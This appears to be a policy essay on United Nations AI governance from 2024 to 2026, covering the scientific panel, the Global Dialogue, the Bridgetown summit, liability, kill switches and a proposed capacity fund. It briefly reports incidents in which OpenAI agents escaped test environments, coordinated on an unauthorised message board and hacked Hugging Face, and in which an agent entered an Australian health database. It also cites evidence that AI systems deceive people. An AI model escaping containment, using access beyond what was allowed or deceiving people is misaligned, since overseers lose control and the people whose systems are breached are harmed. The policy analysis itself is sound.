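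Poorer countries had good reason to ask for a say in AI governance. In September 2024 the secretary-general's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD and G20 AI principles. Only seven countries, all rich, had joined them all. Another 118, or 61% of the UN's members, had joined none, and most were in what the body called the Global South. The count left out regional agreements such as the African Union's AI strategy, so many of the 118 may have had AI policies of their own. But they had no part in writing the texts the most powerful countries had agreed on.

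The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted later that month, responded mainly to the requests for voice and capacity. It promised an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue open to every member, and it asked the secretary-general to suggest ways of paying for AI capacity in poorer countries. It offered evidence and discussion on safety. The advisory body had considered proposing an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet.

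Governments took almost another year to agree how the panel and the Dialogue would work. Costa Rica, where a ransomware gang had paralysed the finance ministry in 2022, led the negotiations jointly with Spain. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the resolution made the Dialogue a place to "discuss international cooperation" and "share best practices and lessons learned". The resolution did not give the Dialogue the power to adopt rules.

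Supporters of the panel did have to vote against the United States. When the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, American diplomats objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, but the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. At most 63 of the 117 could have been high-income countries, so at least 54 developing countries voted in favour, more than ten times as many as signed the Call for Control at its launch. This was still an easy vote, because the United States could hardly punish 117 governments and a panel that studies AI doesn't delay anyone's access to it.

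### The limit on weapons that many already want

Developing countries have asked for a firm limit on one kind of AI, autonomous weapons. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty on these weapons, and Caribbean and West African governments later issued similar calls. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on them. Even if every high-income country voted in favour, at least 102 developing countries did too, about four-fifths of all developing countries.

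These governments acted before the incidents of 2026, and many are in regions where wars are common, so exposure to harm may well have influenced them. They also had little to lose, because a country that cannot build autonomous weapons gives up almost nothing by banning them. India, which has a large army and its own arms industry, voted against a similar resolution in 2023. The main case for a ban is ethical and would apply to rich countries too. At Bridgetown, António Guterres called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

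Wide support has not produced a treaty. Talks in Geneva began in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit the negotiators extended them to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The countries with the most advanced armies can keep waiting regardless of how the General Assembly votes. Developing countries would face the same difficulty if they asked for limits on frontier models, since the countries that would have to implement them could refuse.

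### The panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), the panel warned of harm to users' mental health, the use of AI "as a destructive tool", effects on society and the economy, and difficulty in controlling the technology. These warnings cover both the catastrophes in the argument from exposure and the everyday harms that the argument's critics prioritize.

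Two of the panel's members stressed different dangers when they spoke to UN News. Yoshua Bengio pointed to growing evidence that AI systems deceive people. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was more worried about people deceiving one another. She said the first generation of AI had already made lies spread faster through social media, and that a country cannot be a democracy if its people can't tell fact from fiction. Testing frontier models could reduce the danger Bengio described, but it would do much less about Ressa's, because a cheap model can write a convincing lie.

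Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers did not intend to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online, and they planned a fuller report and a second Dialogue in New York for 2027. Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD, a Canadian research institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he said that if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to the United Nations.

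Guterres also wanted guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports his complaint that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures". He asked for safety, access, capacity and a say in decisions in the same speech. As secretary-general he had to appeal to all 193 UN members, so the speech is better evidence of what he thought they could all accept than of what any one of them wanted most.

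He later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. But according to Quintin Chou-Lambert, another UN official, more than 100 countries were taking part in international discussions of AI by February 2026. If that was right, fewer than 93 of the UN's 193 members had yet to join such discussions, which is hard to reconcile with 111. Guterres may have meant a narrower kind of meeting, or he may have been thinking of the advisory body's similar figure of 118. Even if the true number is lower, the Dialogue brought in many governments that the AI summits had left out.

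### Why so many leaders raised AI in September 2026

In the General Assembly's main debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, gave the number as 135. Neither source explains the difference, but UN News describes the higher figure as a count of leaders during the whole week, so it may include speeches at other meetings. On either count, about two-thirds of the speakers raised AI.

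The speed of the increase matters more. Gill told Goldberg that close to 50 countries had mentioned AI in 2025, so the number almost tripled in a year. The weaknesses that the argument from exposure is based on did not change nearly as fast. In 2025, poor countries already had too few hospital beds and response teams, and Abungu and colleagues had published their paper, so something else must explain most of the jump.

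The incidents of 2026 are the most likely cause. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. Gill named such incidents as the reason for the Bridgetown summit. Leaders also had other reasons to discuss AI that month. AP reports that the chief executives of several AI companies had just said development needed to slow down. The scientific panel had also described the Hugging Face attack in a special brief as the session opened.

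These incidents support only part of the argument from exposure. An agent built by an American company entered an Australian government system, which shows that the danger crosses borders. But the targets were a technology company and the government of a rich country, and neither case showed that a poorer country would have suffered more. A poorer country might have been less likely to detect such an intrusion, and therefore to announce it.

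The totals don't show whether mentions of AI rose faster in developing countries than in rich ones, or how many speakers mentioned unequal harm. They imply only that, even if every high-income country mentioned AI, at least 60 or so developing countries did too. A speech that mentioned AI to attract investors would also count the same as one that warned about a pandemic.

France brought the subject to the Security Council on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council's decisions can bind every country, but only 15 countries sit on it, and five of them, including the United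 States and China, have a veto. The Council therefore could not restrict frontier models against the wishes of either country.

### Why the UN met in Barbados

On 16 September Guterres told reporters that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for the following week, but that a serious one would make sense "at the right moment". On 23 November he and Mia Mottley opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The UN had expected about 150 participants. More than 250 attended, from governments, companies, universities, safety institutes and civil society, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

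A few days earlier, Gill, the UN official responsible for AI, had used the argument from exposure to make the case for the summit. Companies may develop the models in only a couple of places, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there". Many countries cannot test a model built abroad or prepare for a breach of their computers.

But Gill did not discuss how exposed each country is to these risks. His figures for incident response teams show that the poorest countries would have trouble dealing with an attack, but not that they would lose a larger share of their output than Australia would.

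Gill also drew an unusual conclusion from unequal harm, that the countries most exposed to a global problem should have a voice in decisions about it. He told Goldberg that, in Barbados's view, these countries should not have to adapt to decisions made elsewhere but "should help shape them". They could use that voice to ask for stricter rules, looser rules or more money. Abungu and colleagues, by contrast, use unequal harm mainly as a reason to care about frontier safety.

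Barbados is an awkward example of a poor country at risk, because the World Bank classes it as high-income. It is vulnerable because it is small. It has about 300,000 people, few specialists and little influence over a company like OpenAI, and much of its economy depends on tourism and a few banks. Mottley's case therefore applies to small states, rich or poor, while the argument from exposure is about poor states of any size, such as Malawi, which is far poorer than Barbados but has about 70 times as many people.

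She was probably building on her country's experience with climate change. Small island states produce very little of the world's carbon dioxide but are among the places most at risk from storms and rising seas. They formed an alliance in 1990 and used that risk to gain influence well beyond their size. In 2015 they got the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement. Getting money took much longer. Vanuatu proposed a scheme to compensate island states in 1991, but governments did not agree on a fund for climate damage until 2022, and a year later it had pledges of only about $700 million.

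The comparison with climate change makes the AI case look stronger than it is in one respect. Scientists can measure how far the sea has risen around an island and estimate how much of that rise comes from burning fuel, but no one can yet measure how much more an AI catastrophe would harm Barbados than Germany. Although a small state can still point to the existing gap in testing and emergency response, it has weaker evidence than in climate talks when it asks for compensation or special treatment.

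### Liability and the kill switch

Mottley's requests were more specific than Gill's. An interviewer asked her about compensation from a frontier AI company whose agent had broken into a Barbadian bank, and about a "kill switch" that would let her government stop using the company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and added that a buyer's ability to stop the service should be "a condition of the sale".

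The two measures would help with different problems, as three invented cases show.

| What goes wrong | Would a kill switch help? | Would liability help? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that the government bought starts approving false customs claims | Yes, if staff can do the work without it | Yes, if the fault was the company's |
| An agent escapes from a company's tests in California and hacks a bank in Bridgetown | Probably not, because the agent is not part of a service that Barbados bought | Yes, if a court can make the company pay |
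| A criminal uses an altered open-weight model to hack the same bank | No | Probably not, because it would be hard to blame the developer |

The switch helps most with dependence on foreign suppliers, which could leave a ministry unable to refuse a company's terms. But a government that no longer has enough customs officers would hesitate to turn the system off, so it would need to keep some staff and paper procedures ready. Using the switch in Bridgetown would also leave the model running everywhere else, whereas the Paris Call asks developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely.

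Liability, which the signatories of the Paris Call had promised to clarify, is closer to frontier safety because it gives companies a financial reason to prevent damage. If an escaped agent would do $200 million of damage to foreign banks, and better isolation of the test computers would cut the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%, the isolation would prevent $2 million of damage on average. A company that had to pay for all the damage would therefore have a financial reason to spend $1 million on the isolation, but one that never had to pay for damage abroad would not.

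Small states would find it hard to collect compensation. A court in Barbados could order an American company to pay, but if the company had no property there, an American court would have to be persuaded to enforce the order. A condition in a sales contract would not help if the agent came from a company that sold nothing to Barbados, and a company that did sell there could refuse the condition and lose very few customers. Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market. This is a partial answer, because a company could ignore that demand from Barbados, though not easily from the European Union.

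Parties in rich countries could make both requests too. A bank in Luxembourg, for example, could want compensation. But rich countries usually have other means of protection, such as their own security agencies and regulators with some influence over the companies. A state without these may have only contracts and courts to protect it. 谭 reports that Mottley told the summit that a country which cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, and that safety and inclusion are therefore inseparable.

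### What the Call to Action asks for

The summit's hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity as a political appeal, without negotiating it line by line with other governments. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had also called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed stronger institutions to manage AI risks, and regional pools of GPUs to give each country a basic level of computing power.

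The table sorts the requests made at Bridgetown by Mottley, Guterres and other participants into the same four kinds as the earlier UN requests.

| Kind of request | What it included | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Human control of frontier models, independent evaluation, incident reports, liability and a kill switch | AI companies and the governments that host them |
| Access | Shared regional pools of GPUs | Donors and chip suppliers |
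| Capacity | Stronger institutions, tests under local conditions and a global fund | Donors and the countries themselves |
| Voice | A part for small states in writing the rules | All UN members |

Access, capacity and voice were also the main requests in 2024. The safety requests have changed the most. In March 2024 the General Assembly encouraged countries to test AI systems in general, while participants at Bridgetown wanted outside checks on the most capable models and human control over them. The incidents probably explain much of this change too, because an agent leaving its test environment is a failure of control. But these requests came from a secretary-general, a high-income host and a mixed group of participants, so they don't show how many developing countries would insist on them.

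Several of the capacity requests would also improve safety. A day before the summit, the scientific panel published a brief on why it is valuable for countries to test AI in their own languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member at the University of Pretoria, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations to catch up. If a government can test a medical model in Creole, its clinics become safer and its officials learn how AI systems fail.

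Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so it would gain from faster adoption. Many governments that put development first would agree with him, and because the Call emphasizes investment, they can support it without accepting any delay.

### A fund without donors

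Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for some of this. The closing text seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges but names no donor, according to Berliner Zeitung. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* records that he had already asked for the same sum at the New Delhi summit in February, noting that it was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. Nine months and several AI incidents later, no one had publicly promised any money.

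A $3 billion fund divided equally among the 129 developing countries in the UN would give each about $23 million. The whole fund would amount to roughly 44 cents for every person in the developing world. How much it could achieve depends on what the money bought.

*test computers: 129 × $300,000 ≈ $39 million*

*20 specialists in each country at $50,000 a year: 129 × 20 × $50,000 = $129 million a year*

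The first line uses the highest price that Ireri and colleagues give for second-hand computers able to run a large open-weight model. At these prices, the fund could equip a small testing team in every developing country and pay its staff for more than 20 years. The salary figures are invented. Many countries may also not have the specialists yet, and training them would take years and money.

Computing power would use up the money much faster. $3 billion would buy 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI installed about that many at a single site in Memphis in 2024. The chips would also be out of date within a few years. If the main aim is to protect people, testers and response teams are a better use of the first pledges than a large pool of GPUs, though a pool might do more for local companies and universities.

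Part of the network that could spend the money already exists. Guterres said that a UN-backed network for AI capacity had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. Donors could pay these centres to test models for several countries at once, which would suit states too small to staff their own safety institute.

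### The proposed framework and the two AI powers

Guterres also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at Bridgetown. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply these. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was not a treaty or regulation. He told Goldberg that it should also help governments deal with the risks that remain, for example through insurance or by making essential services more resilient.

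Like the proposals Türkiye and Singapore had made in October, common methods and incident reports would mainly help countries without testers of their own. But Guterres also wanted the framework to have "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. It is not clear how oversight would work without binding rules. If OpenAI or DeepSeek refused to let an evaluator examine a model, the framework by itself would give the UN no way to force them.

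The United States opposes stronger UN powers over AI. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A week earlier, Donald Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The American position has changed a great deal since March 2024, when the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first AI resolution. But the United States has not left the discussion entirely, since the UN expected a senior American diplomat at Bridgetown. Gill insisted that the framework was not a treaty, perhaps partly to keep the United States involved.

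China took the opposite position from the United States at the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China has long wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China and Zambia also lead a group at the UN on AI capacity-building. These efforts offer poorer countries much of what they asked for in 2024, and gain China partners and customers. But China could support the UN in general without letting outsiders inspect Chinese models. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either Beijing or Washington had made any commitment at Bridgetown.

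The two governments have agreed between themselves on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. In September, Guterres had urged the countries at the frontier of AI to contact one another and agree on common guardrails to avoid "a gigantic disaster at global level". For a poorer country, such a deal might reduce the danger more than anything the General Assembly can adopt. But that country would have no say in the terms and no right to know about an incident that affected its banks or hospitals.

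Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year, but his term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, Switzerland holds the next AI summit in June, and Britain hosts the G20 in Manchester in December. Only the Dialogue is a UN meeting open to all member states, and the 2025 resolution set it up for discussion. The G20 includes the United States and China, but most developing countries have no seat of their own and would depend on a few members, such as India, Brazil and the African Union, to speak for them.
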